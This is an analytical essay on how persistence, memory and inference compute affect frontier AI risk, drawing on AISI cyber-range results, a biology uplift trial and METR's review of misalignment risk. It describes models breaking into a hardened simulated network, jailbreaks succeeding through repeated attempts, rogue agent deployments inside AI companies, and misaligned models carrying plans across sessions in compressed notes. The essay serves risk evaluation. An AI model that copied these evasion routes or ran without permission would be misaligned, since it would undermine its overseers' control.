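However, this approach can miss a danger if testers don't let the model work for long enough. The same weights can do much more when they get more computing power during use, but *The Inference Gap* argues that the European Union's AI Act and developers' own policies are based on the assumption that training determines what a model can do. A developer could keep its training below a regulatory threshold and still reach frontier abilities by letting the model reason for longer.

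### Twelve break-ins in twelve runs

The strongest case for the view that persistence makes a system dangerous comes from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, points out that real attacks involve dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. AISI therefore doubts that tests of single skills are enough. An attacker also has to remember what each step revealed.

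In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which is modeled on that of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI gave the models one goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems, and no other instructions. The table combines results from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

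| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An equipment fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, and that the fastest run cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, but they don't prove that it always succeeds.

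Several of those conditions made the task easier. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation. Because of a setup error, the models had more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

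The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. I think AISI is right about the models' skill, but the test could still overstate their chances against a company whose security staff are watching for attacks.

That gap looks important because *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found almost no improvement in evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Zero Energy had nobody to evade, so it mostly did not test this skill. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though it still judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

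AISI concluded that both Astra models can break into a hardened simulated network on their own, without a known way in. But it cautioned, in a passage Mathur quotes, that a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Help Net Security that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He expects freely downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027.

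### Why Sol failed

Sol probably didn't fail for lack of memory features, because it can also retain its reasoning and compact a long history. AISI attributes the success of the Astra models to behaviour that none of its earlier networks had produced. The Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent can't combine findings from 15 hours of work without keeping them somewhere, so within-task memory was probably necessary, though it evidently wasn't enough for Sol.

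GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra, so the number of hours a model can keep working is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

On Irregular's tests of single skills, Sol averaged 85% at finding and exploiting software flaws, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. These scores suggest how a moderate difference in ability could become the difference between always failing and always succeeding. If an attack required ten such successes in a row, a model with an 85% chance at each would complete it about 20% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance about 90% of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, but they also face steps much harder than Irregular's average task.

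AISI researchers made a better controlled comparison on The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network that takes 32 steps to defeat. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, with compaction so that it could keep working.

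The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped making progress after relatively few steps. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off only after completing most of the steps, and the three models released between those two were still improving when they ran out of tokens. All five had about the same memory and the same chance to persist, so most of the difference must come from the models themselves.

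Even two versions of the same model can differ. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

### How much more time adds

Persistence does help a model that is already skilled. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

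success rate ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*

Here *T* is the number of tokens the model may use in one attempt, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of *T* adds *b* percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. On the same curve, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

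This limit is less severe than it looks because tokens are cheap. AISI's attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, an attempt with 1.25 billion tokens would cost about $250, which is not much for a criminal who hopes to extort a company. But success rates can't keep rising with budget forever, since they can't exceed 100%, and AISI found that older models gained much less from large budgets.

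A larger token budget can therefore move the same model across a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped its tests at 10 million tokens would have concluded that its model couldn't complete it.

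Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes that evaluators report how performance changes with computing power instead of giving a single score, and that developers update their frameworks to match. This seems better than setting a threshold for persistence itself, because it measures what persistence adds in each dangerous field.

Persistence also helps people who want to get past a model's safeguards. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Such attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can block an account that keeps trying, but a safeguard that judges each conversation separately would miss the repeated attempts.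 OpenAI has improved how its safeguards use information from earlier conversations, so memory can also make a system safer.

### Work that needs hands and patience

An agent attacking a network usually learns within seconds whether a step has worked. In biology, cells may take days to grow, and when an experiment fails, it may be unclear whether the plan was wrong or someone made a mistake carrying it out. An agent that tested one idea a minute could test 900 in 15 hours, while a laboratory that ran three-day experiments one at a time would finish ten in a month.

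AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where agents can check their work, and may help less where feedback is slow, unreliable or missing. A result from a medical benchmark is consistent with this. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria, the average score rose by only 0.3 points. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, added almost 12 points.

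Models on HealthBench also tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. An agent that can't tell when it is right may gain little from working longer. But answering questions about health is very different from laboratory work, so this is only indirect evidence about biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Models had already outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, but such tests don't measure the manual skill that experiments require or whether a beginner can get useful help from a model. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory, either with mid-2025 AI models and the internet or with the internet alone.

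Four of the 77 people with help from AI models completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI help did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

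The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about models in late 2026. A newer agent could help by keeping every failed experiment in memory and using that record to suggest what to change. It might also help trained biologists, who weren't tested in the trial and already have the manual skills that the beginners lacked.

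In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. A developer can't safely test whether a model's weapon design works, so these judgements have to rely on substitutes such as expert opinion and harmless tasks.

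Mythos 5.2 has much better memory than the models in the trial and can reason for much longer. If those abilities made a model dangerous in every field, Anthropic should have found it much harder to place Mythos 5.2 below the higher biology threshold.

### A canary for dangerous AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects mathematical ability to be a better guide to danger than these differences between fields suggest. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but most of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done.

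Understanding AI traces part of the problem's reputation to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. That AI is dangerous because it has enormous practical power and no limit on how it pursues its goal. The real proof took six weeks of work with a mathematician, so proving the hypothesis evidently doesn't require such an AI.

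Yudkowsky's warning doesn't depend on that story, because he argues that a system able to solve such a problem must have reached a dangerous level of ability. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, raises the alternative possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, but he says nobody knows for sure.

The biology trial fits Lee's suggestion better, but it is weak support because its models were far less capable than the one that worked on the proof. The results on Zero Energy make his suggestion less reassuring. Attacking a computer network mostly requires understanding and writing code, so a system capable only in mathematics and coding could still do great damage. If Lee is right, the proof was a reasonable warning about cyberattacks but not about biological weapons.

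### Low risk because of limited ability

Thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons mostly concern people misusing a model, but a misaligned model could be dangerous even when all its users mean well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of one such danger, "rogue deployment", in which agents inside an AI company run without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

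In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

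If the risk is low because the models have limited capability, anything that makes them more capable could raise it, including better memory. A misaligned model with no memory between sessions would have to come up with the same plan again each time, with no record of what it had already done. With cross-task memory, it could save instructions for itself and continue the plan in a later session.

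But people can also find a plan in a notes file. A model that had to write down its intentions would be easier to catch than one that could carry them in its weights, if somebody reads and understands the notes. Reading and understanding them becomes harder when thousands of agents write them, or when they are as compressed as the ones Astra kept while playing ARC-AGI-3.
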